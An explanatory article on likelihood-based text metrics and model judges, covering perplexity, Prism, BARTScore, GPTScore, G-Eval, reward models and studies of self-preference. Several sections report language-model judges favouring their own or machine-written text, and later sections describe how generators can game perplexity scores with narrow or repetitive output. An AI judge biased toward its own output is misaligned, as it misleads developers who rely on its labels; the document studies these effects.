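# Likelihood-based text metrics and self-preference in model judges

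## What are likelihood scores, model judges and AI preference labels?

Automatic text evaluation uses a program instead of a human reader to estimate how good a piece of writing is. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on it because they have far more text to score than people could read. Some evaluators calculate how probable a text is under a language model and use that as its score. Others give a language model the text with instructions and ask for a verdict. Researchers have found that both kinds often score text higher than human readers think they should when the text is predictable to the evaluator's language model or was written by it.

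An evaluator's preference for text it finds predictable is not always a mistake, because predictable text is often good text. A clear, grammatical sentence, for example, is easier to predict than a garbled one. Researchers want to know how much of this preference reflects quality. The answer affects more than model rankings, because developers also use evaluators' verdicts to train new models.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

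A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with four candidates to follow the words "So long and thanks for": "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08). To write, the model picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and predicts again.

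The same calculation works on a text that already exists. At each position one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these numbers is the probability of the whole text:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". A product of many fractions soon becomes too small to handle, so in practice people add logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text.

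Log-likelihood has an awkward dependence on length. Every additional token multiplies the total by a number below one, so a long text will usually have a lower log-likelihood than a short one however well it reads. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average log-likelihood per token, and perplexity is a rescaling of that average:

perplexity = exp( −log-likelihood / n )

Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. If a model assigned equal probability to ten tokens at every step, its perplexity would be ten, so perplexity is roughly the number of plausible choices for each token.

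If a model gives the four tokens in "the company lost money" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, their natural logarithms are about −0.69, −0.22, −0.92 and −0.11, which add up to −1.94. The average is about −0.48 and the perplexity about 1.62. Replacing "company" with "charity", which the model gives a probability of only 0.1, lowers the average to about −1.00 and raises the perplexity to about 2.73. For simplicity, this assumes that the other three probabilities stay the same. The second sentence scores worse even if the organisation was a charity, which would make the second sentence true and the first false.

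Perplexities of real prose are much higher. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of personal narratives before and after newer models rewrote them. The originals averaged 22.8. The average fell to 17.7 after rewriting by GPT-5.4, 20.7 after rewriting by Claude Sonnet, and 21.8 after rewriting by Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-2 did none of the rewriting, which suggests that some of what makes text predictable is common to many models.

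Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it. Perplexities from different models are hard to compare because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, models differ in how they split text into tokens, which changes the n in the formula. Comparisons are safest between texts scored by the same model, or between models that share a tokenizer.

The argument for using likelihood to measure quality is that a model trained on human writing gives high probability to text that resembles it, and people should rate such text well. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) finds this assumption in work going back to 2012. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that human ratings of sentences generally rose with their likelihood under a model, but that the most likely sentences were surprisingly poor. It named this pattern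 the "likelihood trap".

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offer an explanation based on information, measured as negative log-probability. They propose that human-like text carries about as much information as natural language does on average, and that readers dislike text with much more or much less. They described their evidence as preliminary. The best level may also depend on the writer. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that quality peaks at a higher level of uncertainty for human-written story continuations than for model-written ones, although the correlations behind this are very weak.

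### Three kinds of evaluator

A likelihood metric uses the calculation above directly. It scores a text by its log-likelihood under a model, usually given an input such as the article being summarized. BARTScore and GPTScore are the best-known examples. The model only assigns probabilities to words that a person or another system wrote.

A model judge does write something. Its user puts the text into a prompt with instructions, and the model generates an assessment. In pointwise judging the prompt contains one response; a sample in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a step-by-step analysis and then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging the prompt contains two responses to the same instruction and the judge picks one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this as a function from an instruction i and two responses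 to a choice between them:

f(i, rₘ, rₙ) → m or n

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces the pairwise prompt from the chatbot test MT-Bench, which many later evaluations followed. Under this prompt, the judge must briefly explain its comparison and then name the better answer or declare a tie. It must not let the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants affect its decision. The prompt has no warning about familiar wording, and such a warning seems hard to phrase.

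A judge's verdict does not include the probability of the response. A judge could in principle rate the charity sentence above the company sentence even if it assigns the charity sentence a lower probability. But the judge is a language model, and the same network that produces the verdict also produces token probabilities for the text under review. Only experiments can show whether those probabilities influence the verdict.

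The remaining kind of evaluator, the reward model, learns its scores from preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt was judged better. Datasets usually mark the two as "chosen" and "rejected". As Lambert notes, both responses may be correct or both wrong, and "chosen" means only that one was preferred to the other. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but training commonly uses only which response they preferred.

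To build a reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces a single number r for a prompt and response. They then adjust the model until chosen responses get higher numbers than rejected ones. The standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

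If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to about 0.73, and a lead of three raises it to about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the preferred response's probability over all the labelled pairs.

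The finished reward model can then grade new responses while developers train another model, called the policy, to earn high grades. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages in making a chatbot. The model first learns to predict text, then to follow instructions, and this training is part of the third stage.

Preference labels originally came from people, and good ones are expensive. Lambert counts a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, among the smaller ones. Many teams therefore have a language model do the labelling, which is called AI feedback. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, describe it as a response to the difficulty of collecting human labels at scale. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists AI feedback and model ranking among the main uses of pairwise judging.

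A preference label records which response the judge chose, but not why. The label is the same whether the judge chose the response for its accuracy or for its familiar phrasing, so a reward model trained on these labels has no direct way to distinguish the two cases.

### References, and how to test an evaluator

Evaluators also differ in what they compare a text with. A reference-based score measures how well the text agrees with a trusted answer, usually one that a person wrote. A reference-free score compares the text only with the input, such as the sentence to translate or the question to answer. Likelihood metrics and model judges can work either way, but reward models normally use just the prompt and the response.

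*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) explains that developers may want to avoid references because people have to write and check them, and because a single reference is a poor guide when many different answers are equally good, as in conversation or storytelling. Reference-free scoring can also perform well. In grammar correction, a metric built on GPT-2's perplexity reportedly agreed with human ratings better than the older reference-based metrics did. The drawback is that the score has no external standard. A reference that mentions a charity gives the evaluator some reason to reward the word "charity". Without a reference, and with no mention of the charity in the input, the model's own expectations become the standard.

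The evaluator also needs testing, usually by collecting human ratings for a set of texts, running the evaluator on the same texts and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) uses three common measures. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's does the same for ranks, so it is high whenever the two sets order the texts similarly. Kendall's compares how many pairs of texts the evaluator and the people put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. All three range from −1 to 1, and zero means no association.

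An evaluator's scores can correlate well with readers' judgments and still be seriously biased. For example, an evaluator might rank ten human-written stories exactly as readers do, and do the same for ten model-written stories, but add a point to every model-written story's score. Its rank correlation with readers would be 1 within each group. Only a comparison across the groups would reveal the extra point, so a test set drawn from a single source would miss it.

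### Familiarity and self-preference

Familiarity is how predictable a text is to a particular judge, so the same text can be more familiar to one judge than to another. Studies usually measure it with the judge's own log-likelihood or perplexity; *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses perplexity. Likelihood bias is an evaluator's tendency to rate predictable text higher, and unpredictable text lower, than human raters do.

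Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A judge that ranks its own answer first may have written the best answer, so a high rank is not evidence of self-preference without an independent estimate of quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses a panel of outside judges to provide that estimate. It compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank the panel gives the same answer.

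Family preference is a judge's tendency to favor output from other models by the same developer or in the same model line, as self-preference is for its own output. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), no judge scores its own output, so the only possible overlap between judge and writer is a shared family.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 short stories by people with 100 by five different language models. Human readers and a model judge rated the stories for creativity and ten related qualities, with authorship hidden. The readers saw little difference between the two sets. For novelty, they gave the human stories an average of 3.03 out of 5 and the generated stories 3.18, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model judge's averages for novelty were 4.20 and 4.90. Tutone and colleagues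 call this self-preference, but "a preference for machine-written text" would be more exact, since the stories came from five models.

They also calculated each story's perplexity under the judge's own model. Stories with higher perplexity tended to get lower ratings from the judge on all eleven qualities, and the link was stronger for novelty and originality than for surprise or overall creativity. One would expect nearly the reverse for novelty, since higher perplexity means a story was harder for the model to predict.

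Human ratings also tended to be higher for text with lower perplexity, but only slightly; the strongest correlation was −0.23, for effectiveness. So readers may well share part of the judge's preference. The correlations don't show how large that part is, because generated stories are likely to be both more predictable and more polished, and a judge could be responding to either. Separating the two requires comparing texts of equal quality that differ in familiarity.

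## How do BARTScore and GPTScore turn probability into a quality score?

BARTScore and GPTScore follow Prism, an earlier metric for machine translation. All three are useful mainly because they first give the model another text for comparison, such as a human translation.

### Prism

For almost two decades the standard translation metric was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, introduced Prism, which instead uses a paraphrasing model to measure how probable the translation is given the reference.

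They illustrate it with the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid." Higher is better for both scores below, and BLEU has a maximum of 100.

| Sentence scored | Average log-likelihood per token | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | −0.13 | 100.0 |
| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | −0.57 | 41.1 |
| Jason will go to school at the University of Madrid. | −0.99 | 70.8 |
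| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | −1.06 | 78.3 |
| Jason went school at University of Madrid. | −1.43 | 35.5 |

BLEU scores the sentence with the wrong city well above the correct paraphrase, while Prism scores the paraphrase higher. Almost all of Prism's penalty for the wrong city comes from the token "Berlin", which has a log-probability of −10.34, or about one chance in 31,000. Every other token in that sentence is between −0.08 and −0.26. The model gives "Berlin" a low probability because the reference mentions Madrid, not because it has information about where Jason studied.

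The sentence in the last row has the right city but is missing two words, and it scores below the fluent sentence with the wrong city. Most readers would probably rank them the other way round. A single probability combines accuracy with fluency, so you can't tell from the score which of the two lowered it.

Thompson and Post used a translation model with about 745 million parameters, which they trained on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages, without human ratings. To score an English translation, they gave the model the English reference and had it "translate" from English into English, which it had not been trained to do. An ordinary paraphrasing model would have been a worse choice because it learns to change the wording. It therefore assigns higher probability to its own rewrites than to an exact copy of the reference, even though a translation can hardly do better than match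 the reference.

They also noticed that the model penalised added information more than missing information. Their final metric therefore scores the pair in both directions and takes the mean:

Prism-ref = ½ × H(translation | reference) + ½ × H(reference | translation)

where H is the average log-likelihood per token. A second version, Prism-src, needs no reference and is simply H(translation | source sentence).

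On the 2019 test data from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, Prism-ref beat or tied every earlier metric at judging single sentences, except in Gujarati, for which the model had no training data. Prism-src beat every reference-free metric entered that year. But Prism-ref did better than Prism-src in every language pair except German to Czech, which was also the only pair in which Thompson and Post's model translated better than the best system it was grading. They concluded that a model can judge weaker translators unaided but needs the human reference to judge stronger ones. The claim about weaker translators rests on one language pair, which is weak evidence. The claim about stronger ones has much more support. For Chinese to English, their model was 19.2 BLEU points behind the best system but still gave useful scores when it had the reference.

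### The BARTScore formula

Prism assumes that the two texts mean the same thing, which is true of a translation and its reference but not of an article and its summary. Yuan and colleagues removed this restriction. They also avoided training a new model by using BART, an existing general-purpose model that had learned to restore damaged text. Their formula is:

BARTScore = Σ wₜ × log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

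Here y is the text whose tokens receive probabilities, x is the text the model reads first, and wₜ is a weight for the token at position t. The weights could make rare or important words count for more. Yuan and colleagues tried ignoring very common words, giving extra weight to rare ones, and weighting each token by its prior probability. None of these did better than equal weights, so in practice the formula is an ordinary log-likelihood.

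As written, the formula is a sum. In the version that uses prompts, however, Yuan and colleagues divide by the number of tokens, and *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes BARTScore as an average. The choice matters when texts differ in length. A sum falls with every added token, so deleting the last sentence of any summary will improve its score. An average does not automatically favor shorter texts.

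Averaging has its own drawback, because a serious error lowers the score less in a long text. The sentence about Berlin averages −1.06 over 11 tokens. If it continued for another 11 tokens as predictable as those in the exact copy, the average would rise to about −0.60, almost level with the harmless paraphrase "attended", even though the city would still be wrong. Thompson and Post compared the two methods and found that averages agreed slightly better with human ratings.

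### Four directions

Since x and y can be any two texts, one formula produces several metrics. Yuan and colleagues define four.

| Direction | Tokens that receive probabilities | Text the model reads first | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to text ("faithfulness") | The evaluated text | The source, such as an article | Factual accuracy and relevance; also fluency and coherence |
| Reference to text ("precision") | The evaluated text | The human reference | Whether the reference supports what the text contains |
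| Text to reference ("recall") | The human reference | The evaluated text | How much of the reference's content the text covers |
| Average of precision and recall ("F score") | Each in turn | Each in turn | Overall overlap in meaning |

The recall direction calculates the probability of the human-written reference summary, with the machine-written summary as the input. The machine-written summary scores well if it makes the reference easy to predict, which it can do by mentioning the same people and events, even in clumsy sentences. All summaries of one article have the same reference, so summing or averaging its token log-probabilities gives the same ranking. Unlike the source-to-text and reference-to-text directions, the recall direction doesn't directly reward a summary for being predictable itself.

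Anyone who reports a BARTScore therefore has to state the direction. Yuan and colleagues chose it to match how people had rated each dataset. They used recall where annotators had counted how many facts from the reference a summary contained, source to text for fluency, coherence and factual accuracy, and the average for translation, as Prism does.

### Fine-tuning and prompts

The score also depends on which model assigns the probabilities. Yuan and colleagues tested BART as released and two versions with further training, which was meant to fit the model's probabilities more closely to the kind of text being evaluated. The first version was trained to summarize news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. They made the second by training the first on 30,000 paraphrases. Neither step used human ratings of quality.

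The other variant leaves the model unchanged and adds a short phrase between the two texts, either at the end of the text the model reads or at the start of the text it scores. A phrase such as "in summary" makes a summary a more natural continuation of an article, and "in other words" does the same for a paraphrase. Yuan and colleagues used synonyms to build sets of 70 phrases for the source-to-text direction and 34 for comparisons with a reference, then averaged the scores over each set. For translation, where this would have taken a lot of computation, they used only "Such as", the phrase that worked best on the previous year's data.

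### What the 2021 tests found

Yuan and colleagues compared BARTScore with the leading metrics of the time on 16 datasets of translations, summaries and short descriptions written from structured data. Some variant of BARTScore came first in 16 of 22 settings.

In translation from seven languages into English, BART as released had an average Kendall correlation with human judgments of 0.281, well below Prism's 0.326. Training on summaries raised it to 0.317, training on paraphrases to 0.331, and adding the phrase "Such as" to 0.337. COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, reached 0.339. Most of the gain from the phrase came from German, where the correlation rose from 0.205 to 0.238. The other six languages changed by 0.005 or less, and it is unclear why "Such as" should help with German in particular.

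BARTScore's lead was larger for summaries. Its Spearman correlation, averaged over nine tests, was 0.465 without extra training and 0.518 for the best variant with prompts, compared with 0.410 for Prism.

The version of BARTScore trained on news summaries nearly matched people on Rank19, a set of 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The evaluator has to pick the correct one, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The news version reached 0.836, people reached 0.839, and BART as released reached 0.684. Adding paraphrase training to the news version lowered its accuracy to 0.788, and adding prompts instead lowered it to 0.796.

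This near-human accuracy did not hold on every factuality test. On a different set of human ratings, scores from the news version had a Pearson correlation of 0.735 with people's judgments of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the kind it had trained on. For XSum summaries, which borrow less of the article's wording, the correlation was 0.184. A BART model had written those XSum summaries, so the metric was scoring text from a model closely related to its own.

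Yuan and colleagues also looked for bias by comparing how people and BARTScore ranked 24 summarization systems. BARTScore was clearly worse at telling good systems from bad among extractive systems, which copy sentences from the article, than among abstractive systems, which write new ones. The researchers did not explain the gap, but they expected it to matter less as abstractive systems became dominant. Those systems have since become dominant, but a metric whose reliability depends on how a text was written can still mislead when used to compare different kinds of writer.

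### Attempts to repair BARTScore

Lu and colleagues found cases where BARTScore missed errors that human experts marked as serious. One system mistranslated a word and left out another, yet BARTScore scored its output above a better translation. Another system translated the Chinese for "diverse" literally as "more yuan", as if it referred to money, and received about the same score as a competitor that didn't make this mistake.

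BARTScore++ addresses this by trying to correct the text before grading it. It finds the least probable token, tries deleting it, replacing it or inserting a word before it, and keeps whichever edit gives the best BARTScore. Then it repeats the process. In one example, the reference is "Mike goes to the bookstore with my friend on Thursday", and the translation has "Jerry" instead of "Mike", adds "happily", omits "my" and gives the day as Friday. Changing "Jerry" to "Mike" raises the translation's average log-probability from −3.81 to −2.85, and deleting "happily" raises it to −1.89. Adding "my" and correcting the day brings it to −1.24.

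The example also shows that a likelihood metric penalizes an omission by giving the next token a lower score, since the missing word has no token to score. Adding the missing "my" before "friend" raised the log-probability of "friend" from −4.78 to −0.10.

BARTScore++ treats the improvement from these edits as a measure of obvious errors and the remaining distance from a perfect score as a measure of minor ones, then weights the two separately. The gains were mostly small. On Rank19, accuracy rose from 83.65% to 84.18%, just above the human figure. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the method still relies on BART's probabilities to identify errors, so it inherits their faults.

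In *T5Score*, Qin, Yuan and colleagues (2023) changed the probabilities instead. They divide metrics into generative ones, which use a model's probabilities, and discriminative ones, which learn from human annotations which outputs are better, and their method combines the two. The *T5Score* code supports training on translations or paraphrases without ratings, as Prism and BARTScore do, and training on pairs of texts with human judgments. In the second kind of training, the human judgments alter the probabilities, so a high score no longer means only that a text resembles ordinary writing. However, someone has to collect those judgments, which likelihood metrics were meant to avoid.

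### GPTScore

BARTScore changes what it measures by changing the direction or the training data. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, proposed to do it with instructions. By then, large language models could follow a request written in plain English, so an evaluator could describe the quality of interest and let the description change the probabilities. The formula is BARTScore's with a prompt in place of the input text:

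GPTScore = Σ wₜ × log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, T(d, a, S))

The evaluated text is h, and the weights are again equal. T is a template with three parts. The task description d specifies the kind of text wanted, the aspect definition a names the quality to measure, and the context S supplies the article or the reference. A few worked examples can come before these parts.

The template for measuring a summary's fluency begins with "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text:". The article comes next, followed by "Tl;dr" (internet shorthand that often introduces a summary) and then the summary being evaluated. Only the summary's tokens count towards the score. The template for relevance instead opens with a request for a relevant summary with consistent details.

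This prompt requests a fluent summary instead of asking whether a given summary is fluent. The method relies on a fluent summary being a more probable response to that request than an awkward one. Fu and colleagues compared prompts with and without instructions on SummEval, a standard set of human ratings of news summaries. Averaged over all their models, instructions modestly raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings, from 0.358 to 0.372 for fluency and from 0.380 to 0.402 for coherence. Most of the agreement with human ratings was therefore already present in the plain likelihood, without naming any quality in the prompt.

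For conversations, GPTScore instead gives the model the conversation and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the AI's responses are interesting. The score is the probability of the answer "Yes". Because GPTScore doesn't calculate the likelihood of the responses themselves here, this part of the method is closer to a model judge than to BARTScore. The wording of the question also mattered most in this part. When Fu and colleagues used one mid-sized model to predict how interesting people found a response, the correlation rose from 0.308 to 0.486 when the question asked for an interesting response that was also specific and engaging.

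Fu and colleagues tested 19 models, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters, on 22 aspects of quality. They report 37 datasets, counting each combination of dataset and aspect separately, but only nine underlying datasets were used. Larger models were not reliably better. In translation, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters did about as well as the 175-billion-parameter versions, at a lower price.

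Their most surprising finding concerned two of the largest GPT-3 models. They reported that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, did worse than the earlier text-davinci-001 in most settings. The results for individual tasks are more mixed:

- For ratings of whole conversations, the average correlation was 0.135 for text-davinci-003 and 0.543 for text-davinci-001. For single turns the figures were 0.328 and 0.383.
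- In summarization, text-davinci-003 was significantly better.
- In translation, text-davinci-003 was ahead on accuracy and fluency when the prompt contained no examples. With twelve examples, text-davinci-001 led on accuracy and overall quality but still trailed on fluency.

The largest gap therefore comes from the task in which the score is the probability of the word "Yes", so it is weak evidence about how tuning on human feedback changes the probabilities a model gives to ordinary prose. Fu and colleagues called for more work on when such tuning fails.

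### G-Eval scores the rating instead

A few months later, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, kept the use of token probabilities but applied them to something else. In G-Eval the model receives a task description, a definition of the quality to rate, the article and the summary, and fills in a form with a rating from 1 to 5. The model also writes its own list of evaluation steps beforehand, which becomes part of the prompt. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability of each:

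score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

The summary's own tokens don't appear in this formula. If a model gives the ratings 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for one summary, the score is 4.2. If the probabilities for another summary are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 3.8. Without the weighting, both would get a 4.

Liu and colleagues introduced the weighting because models almost always answer in whole numbers and tend to repeat the same one, often 3, which produces many ties. Later versions of the formula, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, also rescale the probabilities of the five ratings to add up to one, since the model gives a little probability to other tokens.

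Sometimes the weighting barely changes the score. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT rated research on a four-point scale, with log-probabilities of about −0.003 for a rating of 3, −5.75 for a 2 and −9.88 for a 4. These convert to 99.7%, 0.3% and 0.005%, so the weighted score is 2.997 instead of 3. The weighting can break a tie between two such papers, but the difference between their scores may mean very little.

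On SummEval, Liu and colleagues report average Spearman correlations with human ratings of 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4, 0.417 for GPTScore and 0.385 for BARTScore. G-Eval asks the model for a rating, while GPTScore measures likelihood, but the two also used different models. The GPTScore figure comes from text-davinci-003, and G-Eval with that model averaged only 0.401, about equal to GPTScore, and did worse on factual consistency (0.386 against 0.449). Most of G-Eval's lead therefore came from the switch to GPT-4.

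That switch was possible only because G-Eval does not need token probabilities. GPT-4 did not provide them at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled each rating 20 times and used the frequencies as estimates. This would not work for GPTScore, because a text of any substantial length is so improbable that years of sampling could fail to produce it once. A likelihood metric needs a model whose developer reveals the probability of text the model did not generate, and developers of the strongest models have not always done so.

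### Use in 2025 and 2026

Likelihood metrics still appear in research, but model judges are now used for much of what they did. Ito and colleagues call both "peer evaluation", in which one text-generating model assesses another. They say likelihood scoring can in principle apply to any writing task, and that its main limitation is needing a strong model for that task. However, they note that a translation model can sometimes rank systems that are better than itself on average. Model judges have the advantage that users can change the criteria by editing a prompt, and they can write out reasons for a score. Ito and colleagues also point out that reference-free metrics have uses beyond evaluation, such as choosing the best of several outputs, filtering training data or providing a reward during training.

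G-Eval's weighted rating is now a routine tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches it, and *AXIS* (2025) uses it to grade language models' explanations of anomalies in time-series data.

Work on likelihood-based scoring has moved to new models and new purposes. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) brings text evaluation to models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, and cites T5Score among its predecessors. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses nearly the same calculation as BARTScore to estimate whether a model's own answer is correct:

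confidence = exp( log-likelihood of the answer / number of tokens in the answer )

The model's confidence in an answer is one divided by the answer's perplexity, so a perplexity of 1.25 gives a confidence of 0.8. The calculation covers only the answer's tokens, because about four-fifths of what the model generated was formatting and a longer explanation. The study also tests asking the model to write down the probability that its answer is correct. These two methods differ in the same way as GPTScore and G-Eval, but here the model assesses its own answers.

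## Why do likelihood metrics favour text like their own model's?

A likelihood metric gives its highest scores to the texts that are most probable under its own model. A system that writes like that model therefore has an advantage over one that writes equally well but differently. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a broader argument that applies to all reference-free metrics, including those that don't use likelihood.

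### Metrics as text generators

A translation system has two parts. One is a function θ that gives a number to any pair of source sentence x and translation y. The other is a search procedure that looks for the translation with the highest number:

output = the y that maximises θ(x, y)

A reference-free metric takes a source and a translation and returns a number, so adding a search for the highest-scoring translation would turn it into a translation system. Trying every possible translation would take far too long, but no competing system could outscore the best one on that metric. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that using a reference-free metric amounts to using one generation model to evaluate others. A reference-based metric is different because it also needs the reference, which the systems under evaluation don't have.

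This is literally true of Prism-src, the version of Prism that scores a translation against the source sentence, because Prism is a translation model. Deutsch and colleagues had it translate a German sentence about a man with a "Kater", which can mean a tomcat or a hangover. The human reference, "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover", gets an average log-likelihood of −1.6 per token, equivalent to a perplexity of about 5.0. The model's own translation, "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat", gets −0.4, a perplexity of about 1.5.

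In another example, the source contains the idiom "mit Mann und Maus", which means "with all means available". The model translates it literally as "with man and mouse", which scores −0.4. The human translation, in which the team "threw everything they had" into its defense, scores −4.8, a perplexity of more than 120. In both examples, the same probabilities cause the model to produce the mistranslation and to score it highly, so the metric can't detect the errors its own model would make.

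The general argument is not enough to show that a metric is biased. A bilingual person who rates translations without a reference also turns a source and a translation into a number, and would rate some translation highest, but that alone would not make the ratings biased. It matters whether the highest-scoring text is also the best text, and this could differ from one metric to another. For likelihood metrics, a short calculation gives part of the answer.

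### What the average score rewards

Take a generator q and a scoring model p. For a given input, q(y) is the probability that the generator produces the text y, and p(y) is the probability that the scoring model assigns to it. The generator's average score is the log-likelihood under p, averaged over the texts that q produces:

average score = Σ q(y) × log p(y)

Since log p(y) equals log q(y) minus log( q(y) / p(y) ), this average splits into two terms:

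average score = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

H(q) = −Σ q(y) × log q(y)

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) )

H(q) is the generator's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are. It is zero for a generator that always gives the same answer. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's probabilities are from the scoring model's. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Both terms have a minus sign, so a generator can raise its score by becoming less varied or more like the scoring model.

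Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, to which p gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Generator | Probabilities of A, B and C | Entropy | KL divergence from p | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to p | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| A and B swapped | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | −1.43 |
| Every answer equally often | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.10 | 0.32 | −1.42 |
| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 |

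The generator with A and B swapped is as varied as p, so it scores lower only because its probabilities for A and B differ from p's. If A and B are equally good answers, this penalty has nothing to do with quality. The generator that always answers A gets the best score in the table, higher than p's own samples. It also scores more than a point higher than the generator that gives every answer equally often, although that generator is slightly closer to p.

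A likelihood metric therefore favors its own model's most probable output over that model's ordinary output. A more accurate scoring model would not change this. Even if p perfectly described how people answer the question, people's own answers would average −0.80, while a machine that always repeated the most common answer would score −0.36.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, derive the same result for diffusion language models, which revise a whole text repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. Researchers often grade these models by the perplexity of their output under GPT-2. Franca and Tong point out that the divergence term also favours narrow generators, because it penalizes a generator for producing texts that are improbable under p, but not for leaving out texts that are probable under p.

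Small changes in variety can have a large effect. In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) show that if the divergence stays fixed, lowering entropy by δ divides perplexity by e^δ. A reduction of 0.1 per token would cut perplexity by about 10% without bringing the generator closer to the scoring model. They compared three diffusion models at several temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. Changing the temperature within the range 0.875 to 1 was enough to reverse the models' ranking, and none of the settings produced obviously broken text.

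The entropy term matters less in translation and summarization, where a system usually returns one output for each input. The system's entropy is then zero, and the formula reduces to the log-likelihood of that output. Such a system can raise its score only by returning text that is more probable under p.

### Probable text that reads badly

The example treats A as an acceptable answer, but the texts to which a language model assigns the highest probability are often defective. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. They used beam search, which looks for a highly probable text by extending several promising beginnings at once. The output named a Mexican university and then repeated the name over and over.

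Holtzman and colleagues traced repetitive loops in generated text to a feedback effect. Each time a phrase recurs, the model gives a higher probability to its recurring again. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including randomly chosen ones. Each repetition therefore lowers the text's log-likelihood by less than the one before, whereas human writing keeps including tokens to which the model gives low probability. They argued that good generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, which conflicts with any metric that always rewards lower perplexity.

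Text doesn't need to be grammatical to score well. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, built nonsense by joining phrases chosen at random from the most frequent four-token phrases in Wikipedia articles. Under GPT-2 Large, real paragraphs had a perplexity of 25.6, compared with 18.2 for nonsense built from the 100 most frequent phrases and 4.5 for nonsense built from the top ten. The model can rarely predict which phrase will come next, but it can predict the rest of a phrase with near certainty once the phrase has begun.

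Franca and Tong produced a more extreme case, a program that lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and then starts again. Its output had a perplexity of 19.6, slightly better than the 20.7 of a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. Real web text had 17.1. Researchers commonly guard against repetition by also measuring how varied the vocabulary is within each text, but the program's output scored higher than real text on this measure. The measure also can't detect that the program produces the same list every time, because it doesn't compare texts with each other.

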